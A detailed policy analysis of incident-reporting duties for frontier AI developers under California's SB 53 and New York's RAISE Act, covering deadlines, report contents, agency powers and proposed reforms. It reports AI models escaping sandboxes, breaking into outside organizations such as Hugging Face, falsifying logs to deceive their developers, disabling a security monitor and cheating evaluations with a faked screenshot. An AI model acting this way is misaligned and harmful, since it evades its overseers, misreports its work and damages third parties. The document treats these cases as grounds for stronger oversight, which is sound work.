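Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken out of their testing environments and infiltrated three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta later disclosed that its systems had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents.

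That is probably correct on the known facts. The accounts of the Anthropic and Meta incidents mention no injuries and no losses near $1 billion. They describe models getting into other organizations' systems, but not models deceiving Anthropic or Meta. If either company has found something like the faked logs at OpenAI, it would have to consider the deception test in the same way.

The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reuters later linked the company to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Neither event would be reportable unless it involved an injury, catastrophic harm or deception of OpenAI.

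The clearest example of the exclusion for evaluations involves an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. A researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. It did so, then built a multistep process to reach the wider internet. Anthropic had asked for the escape, so any deception involved in it would probably fall within the exclusion. Deception in the later steps would be harder to classify, because the researcher had not asked for them.

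KQED cautioned in July that the lack of similar disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean that nothing had happened at those companies, and Meta later made such a disclosure. The same analysis would apply to a break-in by one of Google's models. Access to an outside company's systems would not by itself make it reportable, however sensitive those systems were.

### Proposals to widen the reporting duty

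#### OpenAI's request

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication. The company's global affairs team posted the request on LinkedIn, and Engadget quoted it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a developer's internal controls.

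The wording that Engadget quoted would require developers to monitor, but would not expressly require them to report what they find. Even if California adopted that wording in full, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Monitoring would help, since a developer can't report an event it hasn't noticed, but legislators would also have to amend the definition to cover such attacks.

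News coverage presented the request as a reversal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, said OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Engadget dated the opposition to 2024, but the California bill that OpenAI's leaders opposed that year was SB 1047. Diario TI found that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, in which the company warned about the cost of fragmented regulation, did not name SB 53. Diario TI called the change a shift of emphasis, which seems the safer description.

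#### The governor's September order

On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order directing the state's Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, to gather experts and recommend changes to the law within two months. According to Random Lengths News, the changes were to include widening the legal definition of a reportable event to cover loss-of-control incidents, and the order gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. The order also called for recommendations on independent verification of companies' safety work and on a "kill switch" for frontier models.

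SB 53 already has a loss-of-control test, so the order implies that the injury requirement is the problem. The governor's instruction is also hard to reconcile with the view that the present law works as intended, because Cal OES said in August that the attack was below the threshold, and in September the governor asked for a threshold that would include it.

#### The November report

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later. The Government Operations Agency developed the report after consulting a panel of experts and Cal OES, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), though news reports have often attributed it to the panel. The four outside experts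 were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

So the agency that receives California's reports helped shape a proposal for more of them. The governor's release summarizes the recommendation as "Expand safety incident reporting" and gives no new legal definition. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that, under the report's proposals, the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The September order is still the best public guide to what the wider duty should cover, as it refers to loss-of-control incidents and gives Hugging Face as an example.

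A separate group of researchers had reached a similar view a week earlier in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. The report described SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on further policy, and concluded that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law may not require a report of an attack that its own supporters regard as a warning, which is a fairly direct failure of that purpose.

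### What a wider definition would catch

Legislators' simplest option would be to remove the injury requirement from the loss-of-control test. They could instead turn OpenAI's proposed monitoring standard into a reporting test, so that a developer had to report when its model bypassed a third party's security and compromised confidential information.

Arnold and Llerena favoured a broader approach, in which reporting would depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks. Their possible criteria included unexpected information, signs of advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and evidence that a company's safety or security measures had failed. Loss of control or deception would still be sufficient reason to report, but a developer would not need to prove either one.

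The table applies these approaches to the 2026 events. The entries are estimates, because the companies have published only some of the facts.

| Event | SB 53 now | Loss of control without injury | Breach of a third party's security and confidential information | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Arguable, under the deception test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
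| Anthropic models enter three organizations | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if they reached confidential information | Yes |
| Meta systems enter outside organizations | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if they reached confidential information | Yes |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI model escapes and posts to GitHub | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
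| Mythos breaks out at a researcher's request | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Probably |

The third-party test is the easiest to apply because a developer can usually tell whether its model entered someone else's system, and it does not have to decide what "control" means. But the test would not cover an agent that escaped and was caught just before it reached an outside company, and the state might learn as much from that event as from a successful break-in.

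Removing the injury requirement would make both incidents reportable, but reporting would then depend much more on the phrase "loss of control," which is undefined. A developer would have to decide whether each agent that ignored an instruction was out of control. A workable definition might require that the model left its authorized environment or continued after a command to stop.

#### How many reports to expect

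The governor's release mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. "Dozens" means at least 24, and most of the known disclosures came in the four months from mid-July to mid-November. That pace would produce about 72 incidents a year. This rough guess could be too high, because some of the events happened before July and companies may have searched their records after the Hugging Face attack and disclosed several months of incidents at once. But companies may not have disclosed everything, and the number of agents in use is likely to grow.

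A definition limited to escapes and break-ins might therefore produce between a few dozen and about a hundred reports a year, which a small team could read. The definition would also need a rule for counting incidents, so that the Hugging Face attack, in which 700 agents took part, would not produce 700 reports.

Companies could have to report many more incidents if the definition covered all unexpected behaviour. OpenAI has separately disclosed six more (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Minor cases are far more common. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If each such event required a report, companies that test their models heavily could send thousands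 a year, most of them about behaviour the state already knew was common.

### Objections to wider reporting

The volume of reports is a good reason to draft the definition carefully, but it does little to justify keeping the present one. A test based on break-ins would exclude the fake screenshot and still include the Hugging Face incident.

A harder objection is that if difficult tests create reportable incidents and easy tests do not, companies have a reason to choose the easy ones. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which is work the public should want developers to do. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this problem and propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reports by testing less. They would also allow companies to anonymize and combine some reports. Such reports would suit routine failures but would work poorly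 for a break-in, because officials would need to know which developer to call.

Reporting can also distract engineers who are trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They thought that even events like the Hugging Face breach might allow a relaxed timetable, which conflicts with the November report's 48-hour deadline. A short notice within 48 hours and a fuller report later could satisfy both.

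The public did learn about the Hugging Face attack without a mandatory report, but OpenAI took responsibility only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. The German incident is stronger evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, because it happened in May and came to light through Reuters months later. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

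Any definition based on the 2026 incidents may also become outdated. Sandbox escapes could become so familiar that individual reports provide little new information, while new kinds of events go unreported. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow authority to revise the categories by regulation, so California would not need a new law for each change.

### Where the proposals stand

The November recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session on AI the day before he signed the September order, and his deadline for the report would have let such a session use it. CalMatters' coverage of the finished report points instead to 7 December, when legislators return to Sacramento and can introduce new bills.

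The people responsible for the law are also changing. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener has won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there, so someone else will have to take up the amendments in Sacramento. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, helped lead the 2025 working group that recommended incident reporting. He welcomed the report for Anthropic in general terms. His statement, as CalMatters reported it, praised the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not commit Anthropic to a new incident definition.

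New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 with the same definition that made it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. If California alone removes the injury requirement, a developer may have to report a break-in to Cal OES but not to the DFS office. New York could avoid that difference by amending the act, or perhaps by using the DFS office's power to consider additional reporting requirements.

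## How a report is filed and how fast

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and will have 72 hours to report one to New York. The two deadlines start from different events, so the actual gap between them can be longer or shorter than twelve days.

### Who has to file

In both states, the model's developer must report an incident even if it happens on someone else's premises. California's law requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more ...", and New York's law uses the same phrase. If a hospital loses control of an AI agent built on another company's frontier model and the agent injures a patient, the developer has to report the incident, but the hospital doesn't. Neither law requires the hospital to tell the developer what happened, so the developer may find out late or not at all.

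New York requires all frontier developers to report incidents. The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), imposes the duty on "a frontier developer", with no revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same interpretation. Some other summaries suggest that only large frontier developers have to report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade news item, describes the whole law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The law firm Davis Polk correctly explains in its introduction that all frontier developers must report, but later refers to "large developers". The confusion may come from the penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

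SB 53 also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their models that fall below the computing threshold. New York's law has no such provision.

### What starts the clock

California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 does not define discovery. A developer might find a falsified log on one day and decide a week later that it meets the deception test. If the 15 days start when the developer finds the log, it must investigate and decide within that time. If they start only when the developer recognizes a critical safety incident, a slow internal review postpones the deadline. The first reading better serves the legislature's stated aim of timely reporting. The second is at least as close to the wording, because the developer must discover "the critical safety incident", not just an odd event.

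New York's law is more precise about when the 72 hours start. They run from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Under the second trigger, the period starts once the developer's staff know enough for a reasonable person to believe that an incident has occurred, even if the company has not concluded that the event meets the legal definition.

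The law does not specify which trigger prevails if both apply, but the safer reading is that the 72 hours start at whichever comes first. A developer could argue that it complies by reporting within 72 hours of its formal determination, even if it learned the facts a week earlier. But that reading would let a company set its own deadline, and the second trigger would matter only for companies that never made a determination. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, also warns developers not to assume they can always wait for final confirmation.

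Neither state starts the reporting clock merely because a developer should have noticed an incident. A company with poor monitoring may therefore have a later deadline than one that watches its models closely. The laws also do not specify whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, so an engineer's discovery could start the clock before any executive knows about it. National Law Review advises companies to record when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it.

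New York counts its deadline in hours rather than working days, so a company that learns the facts at 18:00 on a Friday has until 18:00 on Monday.

### The 24-hour rule for imminent danger

Both laws have a separate rule for emergencies. When a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer does not have to tell Cal OES or the DFS office first. If an AI agent has taken over the controls of a chemical plant, its developer should contact the police or fire service responsible for the plant, and the plant may well be in another state. Neither law prescribes a form for this disclosure, so a telephone call could be enough.

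The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. For example, a developer may learn on Monday of an injury that looks like an isolated accident, then discover on Thursday that hundreds of other machines have the same fault. It would then have until Friday to warn someone who could act on it.

A developer that has called the police still has to file with the state, though the wording leaves a little room for doubt. Both laws make the ordinary reporting duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and a reader could take this to mean that the emergency disclosure replaces the report. That would be a strange result, because the receiving office might then never hear about the most dangerous incidents. Pozza and colleagues conclude that a New York developer must make both the disclosure and the report. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá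 a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the Department of Financial Services takes the same position on its website. California's law has the same structure, so the same answer should apply there.

### A worked timeline

In the earlier example, an AI agent keeps running laboratory equipment after a stop command and breaks a technician's wrist. Suppose the laboratory is in New York, and the developer learns all of this at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer also learns that the same agent is operating heavier machinery at another site, where workers are in immediate danger.

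| Filing | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of imminent danger | Police or another appropriate authority | 09:00, Tuesday 2 March |
| New York incident report | DFS office | 09:00, Thursday 4 March |
| California incident report | Cal OES | Tuesday 16 March |

The California date follows the state's general rule for computing legal deadlines, which leaves out the first day.

Developers will often learn the facts more slowly. Suppose at 09:00 on Monday the developer knows only that a robotic arm controlled by its agent has injured someone, which could be an ordinary equipment fault. At 15:00 on Tuesday, engineers find logs showing that the agent received the stop command and carried on. An internal committee reviews the evidence and determines at 17:00 on Tuesday 9 March that this was a loss of control.

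| If the clock starts when | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns of the injury (1 March, 09:00) | 09:00, Thursday 4 March | Tuesday 16 March |
| Engineers find the logs (2 March, 15:00) | 15:00, Friday 5 March | Wednesday 17 March |
| The committee makes its determination (9 March, 17:00) | 17:00, Friday 12 March | Wednesday 24 March |

In New York, the logs probably start the reporting period, because they give the developer good reason to believe that its agent was out of control. If the law had referred only to a determination, the developer would have had another week, and could have gained more time by delaying the committee meeting. In California, a lawyer could defend any of the three dates, but a cautious company would use the earliest.

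If California's legislators adopted the 48-hour deadline proposed in November 2026 and kept "discovering" as the trigger, the California report in the simple version of this example would be due at 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March, a day before New York's.

### What the report has to contain

Both laws list the same four items for a report:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
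- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Three sentences would be enough to report the broken wrist. The developer could write that on 1 March an agent operating laboratory equipment ignored a stop command and broke a technician's wrist, that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury, and that the agent was working for a customer, not in internal use. An official who read only this would not know which model the agent used, how many other customers had it, or whether the developer had fixed the problem. The online forms may ask for these details, but the laws do not list them.

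The four items also omit the date the developer discovered the incident. The deadlines depend on discovery or knowledge, so an official cannot tell from these items alone whether a report is on time. A report filed in June about a January event could be five months late, or the developer could have learned of the event the day before filing.

The second item requires a developer to explain why the incident qualifies. This may discourage reporting in doubtful cases, because a developer that files out of caution has to make the case against itself. Neither law prevents the developer from writing that the event may meet the deception test and explaining its doubts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also offers large frontier developers some reassurance, since they remain free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. SB 53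 has no equivalent clause.

A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report in either state. Neither law requires an amendment, even if the first report turns out to be badly incomplete, and neither requires a final report when the investigation ends. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. An honest first account that later proves wrong would therefore usually not be a violation, and the prohibition does not expressly require anyone to correct it.

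New York can fix this more easily than California. Its DFS office has the power to consider additional reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information", and could use that power to require a follow-up report. California would probably need new legislation.

### What a company can know by each deadline

After 72 hours, a developer should be able to give the date, a basic description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It will probably also know if anyone was hurt. It is harder to establish why the incident legally qualifies for reporting. Engineers may need to reconstruct thousands of an agent's actions to find out whether it deceived anyone. Safety staff then have to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If thieves have copied a model's weights, connecting the copy to an injury could take months.

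New York's 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore has time to investigate a confusing event but must report an obvious incident quickly.

OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. If the companies and the states had treated the attack as reportable, a 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on 24 July. By then, OpenAI could have told a state office which models were involved, that they had left a closed test environment and that they had broken into another company. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August.

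METR and Redwood's finding about the faked logs, the best public evidence on the deception test, came out after both deadlines. OpenAI may have found the faked logs earlier, but if it first learned of them from the investigators, even a careful report on 5 August would have left them out. Under SB 53, OpenAI could then have chosen whether to amend its report. Under New York's wording, if OpenAI had not already filed, the discovery could have started a new 72-hour reporting period, because the logs might have given it its first reasonable basis for believing that the attack met the deception test.

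California's extra twelve days should give a company time to preserve its logs, repeat the agent's task under controlled conditions and check whether other agents have behaved the same way. All of this would be useful to officials, but SB 53 requires the same four items within 15 days that New York requires within 72 hours, so California waits longer without being entitled to a fuller account.

The argument for California's approach is that it lets engineers concentrate on containing an incident and means officials will receive fewer reports that later prove mistaken. This would be more persuasive if the law required companies to report the results of the longer investigation. Seventy-two hours is usually enough time to prepare a four-item notice. Causes and remedies would fit better in a second, compulsory report after two weeks or a month.

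### The portals

California already has a secure online portal for submitting incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. Developers and members of the public use the same link, and both can submit material confidentially. The link is on Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's section of its website.

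In May 2026 the page offered little guidance on how to use the channel. It quoted the law's schedule for risk summaries but not the 15-day deadline for incidents, and it referred readers to the full text of the bill. A company's lawyers can work from the bill, but a laboratory technician or a customer who has seen something alarming would have to work through the statutory definition to find out whether it qualifies. Members of the public have no duty to report and no deadline.

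New York opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae. The DFS office, now formally named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is using the portal to register large frontier developers before the law takes effect. The office will also receive incident reports through a secure portal. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, notes that the portal is behind a login and quotes the department as saying that the public will be able to report incidents once the law is in effect.

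### Registration in New York

The department has told large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. They must set up portal access, confirm that the filer has authority to act for the company, and submit the disclosure statement that the RAISE Act requires.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what the statement must include. A developer must give its legal identity, every name it does business under, and the addresses of its principal place of business and each New York office. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or who held such a stake in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer has to list only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes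 or the information in the statement changes materially.

The most useful part for incident reporting is probably an ordered list of three contacts who must receive inquiries from the state. If an incident report contains only the four required items, an official will at least know whom to call. SB 53 does not require California developers to give Cal OES a similar list.

Smaller frontier developers do not have to register in New York, but they have the same 72 hours to report. The DFS office may not have heard of such a company before its first report. The company may also be using the portal for the first time during an emergency, so it would be wise to learn how to get access beforehand.

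### What companies must publish about their own procedures

In both states, a large frontier developer's published safety framework must cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" this, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this. A general statement that would satisfy California may therefore not be detailed enough for New York.

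Even New York's wording leaves many details to the company. A framework does not have to set a deadline for an engineer to alert the safety team, name the person who decides whether an event is reportable, or explain how the company would interpret a disputed term such as "loss of control". The framework must cover identifying and responding to incidents, but neither law expressly requires it to describe how the company reports them to the state.

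Companies also have a reason to keep these passages vague, because a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for not following its own framework. If it promises to review every suspected incident within 12 hours and takes 20, it commits a violation that a competitor with a less specific framework would avoid. A precise commitment in a framework is therefore more meaningful than a long description of general principles.

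With New York's 72-hour deadline, the procedure a company's staff actually follow matters more than the one it publishes. National Law Review recommends a written escalation process that involves the security, safety and legal teams and names backup staff. It also suggests running a simulated incident to see whether employees recognize an event that may need reporting and reach the right people promptly. Davis Polk advises companies that already have a California procedure to adapt it, but a process built around California's 15-day deadline may have too many stages for New York.

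### Internal-use risk summaries

For the second kind of filing, large frontier developers must regularly send each state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. Smaller frontier developers are exempt.

Internal use includes a company's use of an unreleased model to write its own software. Neither law defines the term, so it is less clear whether tests such as the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack count. The same uncertainty affects the fourth item in an incident report.

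Developers have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, which means making it available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish one. During that time, the confidential summary may be the only regular account of the model's risks that the company has to give the state.

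The normal filing interval in both states is three months, but a developer can set or request another "reasonable schedule". In California, the developer chooses the schedule and informs Cal OES in writing, and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to approve it. In New York, the developer has to request the schedule in writing and the DFS office has to agree. A company that wanted to report once a year could therefore just notify Cal OES, and California's remedy would be to argue that an annual schedule was unreasonable. In New York, the company would have to keep filing quarterly unless the office accepted the change.

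SB 53 does not set calendar dates for the summaries. According to National Law Review, guidance from New York's department requires a filing within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. In the worked timeline, the laboratory injury falls in the quarter ending 31 March 2027, so the summary would be due by 30 April.

The summary might omit a near miss from that quarter. Both laws require a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made, but neither specifies how often it must make one or what the summary must contain. If an internal agent disabled a monitor in February and the company did not reassess its risks afterwards, its April summary could omit the event. If the company did reassess them, the summary might be the state's first notice of an event that did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

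## What the receiving offices can do with a report

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that a developer files. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), does not define "review", set a deadline for it or require a decision. Cal OES does not have to tell the developer whether the event qualified, or tell anyone what it did next. The DFS office will have the same duty in the same words.

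Neither office has to review reports from the public, although these may sometimes be the state's first notice of an incident. A hospital, for example, will probably know that an AI agent has injured a patient before the developer does. An official who reads the hospital's report can at least ask the developer about the injury, which would make it hard for the developer to claim later that it did not know.

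### What Cal OES can require

SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand more information, inspect a developer's systems or order a company to do anything. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose coding agent switched off a security monitor and falsified the log, reports the event in three sentences. An official would want to see the log and know which model the agent used and whether customers have the same model. Cal OES can ask for this, but the developer can decline. If the developer answers, it must do so truthfully, because the act's prohibition on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to published documents.

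SB 53 does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so the police could still seek a warrant for the log if they suspected a crime. But a model can deceive its developer without anyone committing a crime.

Cal OES can compare a developer's incident report with public information, anything a whistleblower has told the Attorney General, and whatever the developer volunteers, but it cannot require the developer to show it the evidence. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors described California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to check their claims. That description overstates the state's power to check incident reports.

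### Passing reports on

Cal OES may send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When it does, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. It can still share a report that carries such risks, and it does not have to record how it weighed them.

The list of recipients omits local governments and private companies. It probably also omits other states, because "state agencies" in a California statute most naturally means California's own. If a developer reported the falsified log to California but not New York, Cal OES would have no clear authority to send the report to the DFS office.

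However, the clause covers only the reports themselves, so Cal OES could use what it learns from them to warn water utilities about a new method of attack, without handing over a report or naming a developer. It already has a suitable channel for public bodies in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network for exchanging information about cyber threats. Cal OES offers them free membership on the same page as the AI reporting portal.

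Internal-use risk summaries are harder to share. The clause on passing reports to other bodies does not mention them, and another clause requires Cal OES to restrict access to "personnel with a specific need to know". Cal OES might therefore never share a summary that contains the first sign of a dangerous model.

New York's rules are looser. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, the DFS office may send both incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase wide enough to include Cal OES. The act lists factors the office may consider, such as the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with others. Even whether to consider trade secrets and security is up to the office. A company that files the same summary in both states should therefore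 assume that New York can forward it, even if California can't.

### The DFS office's powers

The DFS office can write rules, which gives it a way to require information that Cal OES can only request. The act authorizes rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and adds that the office "may consider" further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. This clause probably allows the office to adopt such requirements, since it is in a section headed "Rulemaking authority" and would achieve very little otherwise, but a developer could argue that "consider" only allows the office to study them.

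A rule could require a developer to name the model involved, preserve its logs and answer follow-up questions within a fixed time. According to Davis Polk, the office's regulations must go through notice and comment, in which the public can respond to a draft. The office would therefore need to adopt an ordinary rule before an incident began for the rule to be in place in time.

Without such a rule, the office will depend on the contacts that each large frontier developer must name in its disclosure statement. These contacts are "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the state, but the act does not expressly require them to answer.

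The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could add questions to the form about how a company monitors its agents or whom it calls in an emergency. The answers would give officials some background before an incident, though companies normally renew the statement only every two years.

The act does not give the New York office grounds to reject a complete statement or the power to suspend one after an incident, so the duty to file before operating is weaker than a licence requirement. The penalty for having no statement, or for failing to correct a false one, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company in this category.

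The new office will review the risk assessments and incident reports that companies send, but the enacted text gives it no express power to run its own tests. GovTech reported in December 2025 that the office would "assess large frontier developers" and issue annual reports. Under the enacted text, the office's only power to assess developers is the power to charge them for its costs.

The table compares the two offices' powers. New York's are enacted but do not apply until 1 January 2027.

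| | Cal OES under SB 53 | DFS office under the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | With the Legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | With any governmental entity |
| Share internal-use risk summaries | No express power | With any governmental entity |
| Require more information after an incident | No | Probably, if it first makes a rule |
| Inspect a developer | No | No express power |
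| Order a developer to stop a model | No, but proposed in November 2026 | No |
| Charge developers for its costs | No | Yes, large frontier developers |

### Staff and money

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to implement SB 53, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The agency as a whole would have 1,914 posts and $3 billion. For another new law, the budget proposed three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. On 5 March, committee staff recommended leaving the decision open, so these figures are not final.

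An earlier legislative analysis expected similar work to cost the Attorney General's department in the low millions of dollars a year, well above the request for SB 53. The administration told budget staff that Cal OES's costs were missing from estimates made while the legislature was considering the bill because of late amendments.

The reporting portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees as part of the state's homeland security work. The budget proposed another two posts at the centre for a related project, a playbook for collaboration on AI and cybersecurity, with $717,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the second. The centre is a sensible place to report AI agents breaking into a company, but a less obvious place to report a laboratory injury or a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

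Cal OES has also attracted at least one person who has studied the law closely, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford. But the state is competing with the companies for a small group of people. Two others involved in the report have since moved to AI companies, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI.

Two people could probably read everything that arrives. Cal OES's portal page gives no count of reports received, but the number may be very small, since few known incidents clearly meet the definition. If the six companies most often mentioned as large frontier developers each filed a risk summary every quarter, and a wider definition of an incident produced 100 reports a year, the total would be 124 documents a year, or between two and three a week.

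Investigating the reported incidents would be a much larger job. METR and Redwood Research had OpenAI's cooperation, and they published their limited investigation of the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after the company took responsibility for it. If Cal OES tried to do the same for even a handful of incidents a year, its two proposed staff would have little time for anything else.

The RAISE Act does not set a budget or number of staff for the DFS office, but it requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the office's direct and indirect costs. The act does not specify whether the shares should be equal or depend on something like revenue. Still, New York can hire specialists without competing for general tax revenue. Cal OES's proposed posts would be paid for from California's General Fund, where they would compete with wildfire response.

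### Deciding which reports matter

Ziosi and co-authors include the triage of incident information (deciding which reports need attention first and who should see them) among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They consider it as basic as deciding which companies the law should cover and how detailed those companies' safety frameworks should be.

The order in which an office handles reports can matter even when there are few. Suppose Cal OES receives two on the same morning, one about the technician's broken wrist and the other about the falsified log. The injury report can wait, even though it looks more urgent, if the laboratory has disconnected the arm and nobody else uses the same equipment. If the model that falsified the log also runs software for hospitals, an official should call its developer immediately.

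The four items required in a report would not help much with this decision. Either office could add questions to its online form asking whether the danger is continuing and how many customers use the model, and treat a blank answer as a reason to call. Cal OES could make the answers optional, which would avoid any argument over its power to require them.

Officials also need to decide how much weight to give harm that has already happened. If an office ranked reports by number of injuries, it would put those under the deception test last, even though they are its best early warnings.

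### New York's experience with cyber notices

The Department of Financial Services already requires the banks, insurers and other firms it regulates to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act gives AI developers. The department will therefore be used to receiving incomplete accounts from companies that are still working out what went wrong.

The Chamber (2023), a business association, warned that amendments to the cybersecurity rules would produce too many notices. It called the proposed triggers "likely to be unworkable" and asked the department to limit reports to material events. This was a prediction by an opponent of the amendments, so it is poor evidence that the department became overloaded. But the incentive it described is real, because a firm that faces a penalty for failing to report and none for reporting unnecessarily will tend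 to report.

The RAISE Act already has the kind of threshold the Chamber wanted, and arguably a much higher one, so the DFS office is more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

The Chamber also wanted the department to share information with firms as well as receive it, and cited a federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure as a model. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires the receiving office to send anything back to developers. This is a missed opportunity, because a developer that learned how a competitor's agents had escaped could check its own systems for the same weakness.

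The comparison with banks is weaker after a notice arrives. The department licenses and examines many of the firms that send it cyber notices, so it can follow up through an existing relationship. The RAISE Act does not give it the same power to examine AI developers.

### The emergency shutdown proposal

The recommendations in California's November 2026 report, which the governor wants legislators to adopt, would give the state much stronger powers. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.

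The proposal would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

CalMatters described the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If a refusal is required, officials would first have to ask the company to act and establish that it had refused. Otherwise, they could overrule a company that was cooperating but, in their view, moving too slowly.

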